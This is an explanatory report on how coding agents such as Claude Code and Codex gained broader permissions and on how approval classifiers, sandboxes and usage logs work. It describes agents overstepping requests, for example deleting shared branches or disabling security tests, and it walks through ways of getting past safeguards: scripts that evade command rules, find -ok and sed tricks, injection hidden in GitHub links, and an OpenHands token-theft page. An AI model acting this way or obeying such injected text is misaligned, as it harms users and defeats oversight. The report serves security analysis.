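# How fast deployed AI agents gained broader permissions in 2025 and 2026

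## What an agent's permissions are and how they can fail

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands on a computer and reach other services over the network. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents built mainly for programming. A developer types in a task, such as "fix this bug and publish the change", and the agent works through it while the developer watches or does something else. The agent's permissions determine which files, systems and networks it can reach and when it must stop and ask. Users and makers loosened those permissions during 2025 and 2026.

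### One task, one action at a time

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot run anything by itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the loop through which a program around the model turns this text into actions. The program sends the model the developer's message, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the developer or a request for a tool call, which is one action, such as a shell command or web request. The program carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. When the model returns no tool call, the loop ends and control goes back to the developer. The process from the developer's message to the end of the loop is called a turn, and one turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

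Anthropic gives a similar example, a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and they pass. Publishing the change takes at least two more calls, one to record it with git, the version-control program, and one to push it to the team's shared repository.

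The agent needs file access to read and edit code, and shell access, meaning use of the command line, to run the tests. Shell access is broader than it seems, because a test suite is a program that, without further limits, runs under the developer's account. It can open any file the developer can open and contact any server the machine can reach. To push its changes, the agent also needs network access and a stored credential that lets the machine write to the repository.

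An agent's software checks the model's request before executing it. According to Anthropic, when the model requests `git push`, Claude Code first runs any checking scripts the user has attached, then looks for a rule that forbids the command, then for one that requires asking a person. It then applies the permission mode, the setting that determines which calls run at once, which need approval and which the program blocks. Next it checks the allow rules, stored rules that let a class of commands run without asking again. If none of these steps settles the matter, Claude Code asks a person.

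An agent's permission mode largely determines which actions it can take without asking. Under manual approval, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes it, the agent can read source code immediately but needs a person's approval to run tests, edit code or push changes. Under bypass mode, which users also call YOLO mode, it can do all of this immediately, and only a few actions, such as deleting the home directory, are held back. Some products also offer automated review, in which a second model approves or blocks actions instead of a person (Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and OpenAI calls its version Auto-review).

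When a developer using Claude Code refuses a tool call and types a reason, the model receives that reason as the result of the call and usually tries another way. If the developer gives no reason, the turn stops.

### Allow rules and the trouble with Python

When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs the tests in a JavaScript project, the developer can approve it once or tell the program not to ask again for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. The second choice saves an allow rule, which Anthropic says applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. A developer who chooses it to avoid repeated prompts while fixing one bug therefore also allows these commands when working on later bugs.

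Such a rule can permit much more than the command it names, because some commands exist to run other commands. Suppose the developer lets the agent run anything that begins with `python`. The agent can edit files in the project, so it can write a Python script that deletes a folder, reads a password file, contacts a server or starts any other program on the machine. Even if the developer has forbidden `git push`, the agent can write a file called `publish.py` that runs `git push`, then request `python publish.py`. The program compares that line of text with its rules and runs the command, because the line begins with `python` and does not contain `git`. Similarly, a rule against reading a particular file does not stop a Python script from opening it.

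Anthropic evidently sees the problem, since Claude Code suspends rules like `Bash(python*)` whenever a session enters auto mode because they allow arbitrary code execution. The rule for `npm test` stays in force because it is classed as narrow. That classification is generous, because the command runs source and test files that the agent may have just edited.

Even a carefully chosen list of allowed commands can fail to restrict an agent. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) attacked two proprietary agent products, including an assistant for GitHub bug reports that was limited to a fixed list of commands. Its developers had left out `rm`, which deletes files, and had banned the `-exec` option of the search command `find`, which runs other programs. The testers still ran arbitrary commands by using a similar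 option, `-ok`, and a little-known feature of the text-editing command `sed`.

### Sandboxes, tool servers and skills

A sandbox limits what a running command can access, however the command is worded. The operating system blocks writes outside the project folder and connections to unapproved servers, whichever program attempts them. With both limits in place, `publish.py` has no direct way to send the developer's files to a stranger's server, whatever code it contains. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that the file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys, which let a developer log in to other machines. Without the file limit, it could alter files to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

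Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic, and the built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it. The University of Vermont describes these as two paths to the same files, so a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Users can also exempt commands that fail inside the sandbox, but if they exempt Python, the agent can write a script and run it with full access. If a sandboxed command fails and the agent retries it outside the sandbox, a matching allow rule approves the retry without a prompt, unless the user has turned such retries off.

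Besides files and a shell, the bug fix may require access to an issue tracker, where the bug report probably is. The developer can connect the agent to the tracker through an MCP server, a program that offers agents tools or data through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. The agent can then read the report and post a reply, but neither Claude Code's shell sandbox nor Codex's covers what the server does. Bolin notes that MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

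A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Here it might hold the team's release routine: run the tests, raise the version number, write a note on the change, and push. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* recommends that developers write their manual checks into a skill so the agent can verify more of its own work, which also means the developer steps in less often. The model receives the instructions much as it receives the developer's own words, and the scripts are ordinary programs.

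### Access, autonomy and scale

These settings govern two separate quantities, access and autonomy. Access is the set of files, systems, credentials and networks that an agent can reach. Autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* calls the access setting "sandbox mode" and the autonomy setting "approval policy", and a user can switch approvals off under any sandbox mode. A Codex agent that can only read files and never asks for approval has a lot of autonomy but very little access. Automated review is also a control on autonomy. Anthropic calls its reviewing model "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". A third quantity, scale, is how long agents run and how many run at once.

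In the bug-fix example, one agent works in one project folder and a developer approves every command. If she connects the agent to the customer database so it can look up the record that triggers the bug, and still approves every call, only its access grows. If she instead lets it edit files and run tests without asking, and doesn't connect the database, only its autonomy grows. If she keeps the original settings but opens five sessions on five bugs, only the scale grows.

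In practice, broadening an agent's permissions in one way tends to broaden them in another. One person running five sessions under manual approval gets five streams of prompts, and Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Codex can run scheduled tasks in the background, with approvals switched off wherever the organisation's policy permits it. Permissions can also spread through orchestration, which means coordinating several agents, or an agent and its subagents, on one body of work. In Claude Code, a subagent inherits bypass mode from the session that started it, so turning the mode on for one agent also turns it on for every subagent it launches.

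### Five ways it can go wrong

Two of the five failures need no attacker. One is a destructive mistake, in which the agent destroys something valuable while trying to do its task. For example, it might reset a project to get a clean start and discard a day of uncommitted work, or run a delete command on a variable that holds the wrong path. The agent can do this without network access if it has permission to write files or run shell commands. Credentials for a cloud account extend the damage from one disk to a company's servers. Autonomy matters because it removes the chance for a person to notice the mistake before the agent acts.

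An agent acts beyond the request when it runs a command that works as intended but that nobody asked for. "Publish the change" could mean pushing to a side branch, opening a pull request (a proposal that colleagues review before it joins the main code), merging that request, or putting the new version on the live site. An agent that interprets the phrase broadly might approve its own pull request or comment out a security test that blocks the change. Anthropic's auto mode allows ordinary pushes but blocks production deployments and merges that no person has approved. To act beyond the request, an agent usually needs credentials broader than the task requires and the autonomy to use them, though it can disable a test with only permission to edit files.

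In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. The model receives the developer's instructions and this content as one run of text, so it can follow the hidden instructions as if they came from the developer. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term, advises assuming that anyone who can get text in front of the model fully controls what the agent does next. Eykholt and colleagues tested an attack that required only the right to open a bug report. The attacker could put instructions inside an empty link, which GitHub displays as blank space. A developer who looked at the report and tagged it for the assistant saw nothing odd, but the assistant processed the raw text. The instructions made it connect to the testers' server and give them a command line on the host machine. Any agent that can read outside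 content is exposed to injection, but the harm depends on what the agent may do without asking and what a person will approve without knowing where the request came from.

An agent can bring in an attacker's code by installing a malicious package or skill as part of its task. A fix may require a new software library, for example, and many libraries run code as soon as they are installed. A malicious skill can do harm through both its scripts and its instructions. These attacks require the agent to have permission to download and run code, which then has the same access as the agent's shell. Anthropic's auto mode blocks the agent from downloading a script from the internet and immediately running it. But it lets the agent install libraries that the project already lists, so the agent can still install a compromised version of one of them.

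In the last failure, a stranger gives the agent instructions directly. Some agents and MCP servers, including self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw, accept instructions over a network connection. If strangers can reach that connection from the public internet, the agent or server is an exposed instance, and anyone who gets past a missing or weak login can command it without tricking the model. For example, if the developer opens a tunnel to her laptop so that she can follow the bug fix from her phone, anyone who finds the address may be able to give the agent tasks, with all the access she granted it. Manual approval gives no protection if the stranger can also answer the approval prompts through that connection.

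### Three conditions for data theft

Prompt injection can lead to stolen data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". He illustrates it with security researcher Johann Rehberger's attack on OpenHands, a coding agent. The agent reads a web page containing instructions, presented as a request for help with "debugging", to search the machine's settings for GitHub access tokens, encode them, and open a web address with the result attached. The tokens are the private data, the page is the untrusted content, and opening the address sends the tokens to the attacker.

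An ordinary bug fix can meet all three conditions without anyone being reckless. The project folder holds private code and perhaps a password for a test server, the bug report came from a stranger, and the agent has a network connection because it must publish the fix. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is removed. Willison would cut the network connection, though he concedes that network access is much harder to control than file access. He rejects using another AI model to spot attacks because he thinks a detector that sometimes misses them is no security defence.

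His condition covers only data theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still follow a hidden instruction to delete the project or to slip a flaw into the fix. Data can also leave by routes other than web requests. A commit to a public repository or a reply under the bug report can contain a password, so Anthropic's auto mode treats commit messages and comments on public repositories as outbound content. An agent that has been told to publish its work needs such a route, but its user can restrict it, for instance with a Claude Code rule that requires a person to approve every `git push` while the rest of the work runs without asking.

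## How the default settings of coding agents changed

A new default permission mode can affect developers who never open the settings. In early 2026, new Claude Code sessions asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls that default "purposefully conservative" but says it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. By early November, new interactive sessions on nearly all accounts started in auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions.

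### From preview to default in Claude Code

Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026, according to its release notes, *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026). It was initially available only on the Team plan, and developers had to enable it with a command-line flag. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* adds that a Team administrator had to approve it beforehand and that it did not work on third-party platforms.

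Anthropic then made auto mode available to more users, adding it to the Pro plan in the week of 18 May. Two weeks later it reached Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft Foundry, cloud services that resell access to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that users of those services had to set an extra variable to see auto mode until a release on 10 July removed that step. New sessions still started with manual approval throughout this period.

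On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic had announced the change a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported it on the day it took effect. Developers who had stored a different default kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once about switching. Enterprise customers, API users and cloud customers stayed on manual approval so that administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to move them to auto mode within about a month.

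On 23 September Anthropic still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise plans, API keys and the cloud providers. By 24 November it listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan and provider for anyone running version 2.1.283 or later in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The documentation does not give that version's release date, but Anthropic's change log mentions the later version 2.1.288 on 4 November, so the switch probably happened between late September and early November. Enterprise computers running older versions still start in manual approval.

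Scripted runs still start in manual approval rather than the new default. Because no person is at the keyboard, Claude Code refuses any call that would need a person's approval unless the developer has arranged for its approval in advance. Sessions also start in manual approval if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, or if auto mode does not support the model. Administrators can turn auto mode off altogether.

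Anthropic's other apps have a separate timetable. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It set no date for the Enterprise plan, where the default has changed in Claude Code, but promised to email administrators before changing it in the other apps.

Anthropic also kept changing what auto mode permits. In the original design, the model that reviews actions (the classifier) blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. Since the summer, it has allowed pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, except side branches whose names mark them as deployment targets. Over the same months, Anthropic added blocks on other actions, such as disabling a security test or requesting credentials from a cloud machine's internal address.

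On 9 November, Anthropic loosened permissions again for "mods", extensions that can make their own tool calls. In auto mode, mods that Claude writes can now turn on without asking. A mod's own calls also raise no prompt, even when the developer has a rule that requires one, such as a rule to ask before every `git push`. Deny rules still block these calls.

### How auto mode decides on an action

In auto mode, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed series of steps, and the first step that applies determines the outcome. Stored rules come first, so a command that matches an allow rule usually runs without further review. Exceptions include writes to protected paths, such as Claude Code's own configuration, which go to the classifier even when an allow rule matches.

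If no rule applies, Claude Code automatically approves two kinds of action: reading and editing files in the project folder. When the agent edits auth.ts to fix the failing tests, no person or model reviews the edit before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies this on the grounds that developers can inspect such edits afterwards through version control. Claude Code asks the developer for permission the first time the agent uses its file tools to read something outside the project.

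Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of subagents. In the original design, the classifier has two stages. A quick pass outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking, and a slower pass reasons about the actions that the first one flagged. Most actions clear the quick pass, so the slower one rarely runs. Since the autumn, Anthropic's servers have been taking over the review in many sessions. If a server meant to review an action returns no decision, Claude Code denies the action.

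Claude Code's own classifier receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the results of those calls, so text from a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's own commentary, because an agent could write a persuasive excuse for a bad action. But if the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the developer never mentioned, the classifier lacks the information to tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. A separate filter scans the tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning when they look like an injection attempt.

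Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the developer has authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block that command because the user may have meant only local copies. Consent must also be specific, so telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) authorises nothing unless the developer names the branch.

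A prohibition needs less detail. If the developer types "don't push", the classifier blocks later pushes that it would otherwise allow. But that instruction exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and tries another approach. The developer gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to prompting a person for approval. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on, so the pause can be very short. In a scripted run with nobody to give approval, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues working.

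Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules because it checks allow rules before it uses the classifier. A rule that permits any command beginning with `python` would approve those commands at the first step, and the classifier would never receive the commands that can do the most damage. With that rule suspended, a command such as `python publish.py` goes to the classifier along with the earlier call in which the agent wrote the file, so the classifier can evaluate what the script does. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

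The suspended rules take effect again when the developer leaves auto mode. If one of them lets the agent run Python scripts without approval, a developer who switches to manual approval to be more careful removes the only review those scripts had.

### Codex's sandbox and Auto-review

By April 2026, OpenAI's Codex had looser manual approval than Claude Code, but it used a sandbox to compensate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this Default mode. The agent could read files, edit within set folders and run local commands without asking, but it had no network access. It had to request approval for anything further, often for routine actions such as fetching a web page. The alternative, Full Access, removed both the sandbox and the approval requests, so only the model's training to obey OpenAI's policies restrained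 what it did on the user's machine.

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in late April, keeps Codex's sandbox but has a separate agent, instead of a person, review requests to act outside it. For example, a coding agent that has fixed a bug may ask to run the push command outside the sandbox because pushing needs network access. The reviewing agent approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits don't change. That is correct about the settings, but each approval still allows an action outside those limits without a person reviewing it.

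OpenAI's reviewer gets more context than Anthropic's classifier. It receives the outputs of tool calls and the agent's visible messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. It can therefore find out where a job name came from. This access also lets text planted by an attacker reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they do not expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees.

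When the reviewer denies a request, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the turn. A user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and may deny it again.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would have required 720 interruptions, so the system reduced interruptions by a factor of 240 in this example. OpenAI's general figure for the reduction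 is a factor of roughly 200.

Even before Auto-review existed, about 93 per cent of the actions in the snapshot would have run without approval in Default mode. Auto-review approved another 713. These actions reach outside the sandbox, so they matter more than their share of the total. The snapshot doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were right, or whether a person would have decided differently. OpenAI labels it illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox settings.

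Broad permission rules also weaken this arrangement. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users whose rules allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent in bypass mode. OpenAI responds by advising users to allow only narrow commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and warns that broad rules can remove the boundary that Auto-review protects.

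The latest evidence on Codex's default settings is from early June 2026, when a new session ran in a sandbox with the network off and a person answered its requests. OpenAI's documentation from late May describes Auto-review as a setting the user selects, and outside researchers who tried Codex in the following weeks found it switched off. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July, according to Anthropic, which had commissioned tests of the old one. The evidence from June is therefore a weak guide to the current default.

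### Five agents from two companies

Michael and Roesner of the University of Washington tested Codex and four other commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares the agents with 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. The other four were the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and its agent mode, which operates a remote browser. In late May and early June, they gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the study and gave the desktop agents access to a local folder. They repeated tasks such as drafting and sending an email under each available setting, then tried to withdraw the permission.

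Four of the five prompted users for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode did so for every action its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve these actions in advance. By contrast, its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser and opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

Users of the Claude chatbot could mark each tool as "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Even with "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the request appeared in the browser's log as needing no approval. Users could prevent this only by disabling the tool entirely. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behavior on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke permission for a folder once it was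 granted, and an old session still had the permission when they reopened it.

Codex did better on this point because its automated review had a visible switch. But the switch applied to every tool in a session, so a user could not have a model review web requests while she reviewed file deletions herself.

The 21 academic proposals focus on features that these products mostly lack. Twelve are designed to reduce the user's effort, for instance by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the request. Eleven express permissions in a precise form that a program can reason about. Twelve enforce permissions with ordinary code or direct user decisions rather than an AI reviewer, which might judge the same action differently another time. None of the 21 does all three. One system, MiniScope, calculates the smallest set of privileges that a task needs. Only six proposals clearly let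 users change a permission after setting it, which most of the commercial products allow.

All five commercial agents come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the study adds more kinds of agent to this account but no other makers. The researchers also studied closed, fast-changing software from the outside. Their case against relying on settings labels is still strong, because a count of users who had selected "Needs approval" would have overstated how often a person approved anything.

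### More autonomy, or a check on bypass mode?

One can read the new defaults as a plain increase in autonomy, since more actions run without a person. They can also be read as a repair. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that frequent prompts drive people to switch off approval altogether, and a reviewing model is then better than nothing. The difference shows in the bug fix, for a developer who has stored no rules of her own:

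| Mode | Edit a project file | Run the tests | Push the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual approval | a person decides | a person decides | a person decides |
| Claude Code, auto mode | runs at once | classifier decides | classifier decides |
| Codex, Default mode | runs at once | runs in the sandbox | a person decides |
| Codex, Auto-review | runs at once | runs in the sandbox | reviewing agent decides |
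| Bypass mode or Full Access | runs at once | runs at once | runs at once |

Auto mode is a clear loss of control for someone who used to read every prompt. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for such a user and says it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. For someone coming from bypass mode, it is a gain, because a model now reviews the tests and the push. For a developer who used manual approval with a broad Python rule, the effect is mixed. Her agent no longer waits for her approval before editing files, but the model now reviews Python scripts that used to run without review.

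The August change affected these groups differently. Claude Code starts in the mode set by a launch flag. If there is no flag, it uses the mode in stored settings, and if none is stored, it uses the built-in default. Users who launch it with the bypass flag therefore stay in bypass mode. Users who have saved bypass mode as a preference also stay in it unless they accept the offer to switch. The new default automatically moved only users who had never picked a mode. Before August their sessions started in manual approval, so the direct effect was to widen what agents do on their own.

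The new default itself broadened agents' permissions, but it drew people away from bypass mode only if they chose to switch. There was plenty of room for that shift, since Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The company also reports that one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. Other bypass users may well have switched too, but Anthropic did not say how many.

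The default also affects how long an agent runs. Claude Code's auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, and Anthropic cites tasks that take several hours as a reason to use it.

The agent's access stays the same, and in Claude Code it can be very broad. When Anthropic previewed auto mode in March, it recommended using it in isolated environments. By September, Anthropic's table of common setups listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an additional defence. If a developer accepts the defaults and leaves the shell sandbox off, the agent's commands can now reach anything her own account can, and a model decides which commands run. Under Codex's default as of June, the same commands would have started in a sandbox without network access.

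## What Claude Code's usage logs show about approval

Many developers loosened Claude Code's approval settings before auto mode became the default, and Anthropic's usage logs record how they did it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* gives the most detailed account of the logs. It was published on 18 February 2026, about five weeks before auto mode's first release.

The study draws on data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, so it can measure how long the agent works and when the user approves or interrupts. It cannot reliably tell which API requests belong together, so it examined individual tool calls there. Because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, Claude classified them, and Anthropic checked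 the results against internal data where it could.

### Approval and interruption as users gain experience

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 per cent of them on full auto-approval, with no manual approval of Claude's actions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Claude Code did not yet have a second model reviewing actions in the user's place. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, stopping it mid-task in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

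Anthropic arranged the sessions by how many the user had already run, so the rise from 20 to 40 per cent shows a difference between new and experienced users, not a doubling of auto-approval across Claude Code over time. The overall share depends on how many sessions come from each group. Suppose newcomers auto-approve 20 per cent of their sessions, veterans auto-approve 40 per cent, and each group runs half of all sessions. The overall share is then 30 per cent. If the newcomers' sessions triple, it drops to 25 per cent, although nobody has become more cautious. Something like this may well have happened, since Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February.

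The curve may reflect differences between users as well as changes in their habits. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start. Anthropic describes "a steady accumulation of trust" but acknowledges that part of the shift may come from users adjusting a product that asks for approval by default.

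Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) used Claude to rate how well users understood the task at hand in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude Code took about five actions per prompt from novices and about twelve per prompt from experts. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After controls for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point scale came with 9 per cent more actions, or roughly 40 per cent more from novice to expert.

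The June study also found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in a session but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Developers who respond to a permission prompt are therefore usually judging a choice Claude made.

### Do experienced users monitor instead of approving?

Anthropic reads the rises in auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise the agent. Newcomers approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

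That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. Anthropic reports the auto-approval and interruption rates separately, so they don't show whether the same people do both. In a footnote, the company says experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also sampled 500,000 interruptions and had Claude identify the reasons. In 32 per cent, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. The list doesn't include stopping a dangerous command, though some of the corrections may have done that.

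Interrupting an agent also helps less when its actions finish quickly. A user who sees the agent rewriting the wrong module can stop it after a minute and lose little, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before she has read it.

Public logs allow a partial check. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They pushed back far more often after a turn had ended, correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts. These developers clearly check the agent's work, but mostly after the turn, which is too late to prevent harm such as a leaked password.

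Baumann and colleagues also disagree with Anthropic about how often Claude asks for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the public sessions, Claude asked in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted. The developers in this sample are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, so they may work differently from Anthropic's wider user base. Even so, the conflicting results make it uncertain whether Claude's questions can substitute for approval.

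Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Fifty-seven per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which fits Anthropic's account. The most common reason for intervening, at 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34 per cent intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

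Wu and colleagues then looked for signs that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer review or more safeguards, and found none. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 pairings, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. None of the 110 pairings between autonomy and safeguards showed a significant link. Developers who grant a lot of autonomy may still watch the screen more closely, which these comparisons did not measure. The sample is also small and self-selected, the answers are self-reported, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as unusable or suspect.

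Some Anthropic customers describe leaving their agents to work for long periods without watching them. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro says he opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. A manager at Garner Health says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. Auto mode's classifier was reviewing actions in these sessions, but the people were not doing the monitoring that Anthropic had described in February. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks every tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. This is closer to the supervision Anthropic described, because he saves his attention for the actions that could do the most damage.

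Experienced users step in more often, and many developers say they watch the agent, but the evidence doesn't show that watching catches the dangerous actions that approval was meant to catch.

### How long a turn lasts

Anthropic reported that the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds, varying only between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

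The well-known near-doubling in turn length is a change at the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. That length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that it may have fallen because many new users changed the mix of sessions, and because people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

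Other datasets give different lengths. Baumann and colleagues found a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes in their Claude Code sessions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses telemetry from the analytics company's clients in spring 2026, gives a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. These figures don't establish an increase over time, because each comes from different users and Jellyfish measured in whole minutes.

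A long turn may also contain little work. Jellyfish counted idle time, and in its small sample of very long runs, one agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing. A faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn, and so can subagents that divide it among themselves. Turn length measures how long an agent goes without human input, so it is a better guide to scale than to autonomy. An agent that reads files for an hour may have narrower permissions than one that deletes a database in its first minute.

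Vorwerck gives a much larger figure from August. She writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, but she does not explain how Anthropic calculated this. If approval prompts count as interruptions, auto mode would lengthen the time between interruptions by removing those prompts, even if developers gave Claude the same tasks.

### Could models handle more autonomy?

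Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It offers three pieces of evidence. The longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were catching up with abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR, which tests AI models' abilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

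The METR comparison can't show how large the gap is, as Anthropic partly concedes. The five hours are the time a person would need, and the 42 minutes are the time Claude spent running. A model that finished a five-hour task in 42 minutes would have no unused capacity on this measure. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, and a 50 per cent success rate would be far too low for many jobs that developers delegate. Baumann and colleagues repeated the comparison with METR's newer estimate of 12 hours and their own figure of 55 minutes, but they too compared the time a person would need with the time a model spent running.

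The rise may also have been less smooth than it appears. In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 went above 150 minutes soon after release and then settled near 90, while the older Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100. New models may therefore change how long people let agents run, at least for a while.

The staff figures are better evidence that Claude could do more of the work, although the success ratings came from Claude itself. Employees may have intervened less because Claude needed less help or because they were paying less attention. The rise in success makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the second. More importantly, an agent can finish a task and still do something nobody asked for, such as deleting a colleague's branch while fixing a bug. Measures of task success don't capture such actions, so a deployment overhang in competence is not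 a reason to think that broader permissions would be safe.

### Tool calls by other companies' agents

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. Claude judged that 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. It also judged that a person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the calls, and that only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

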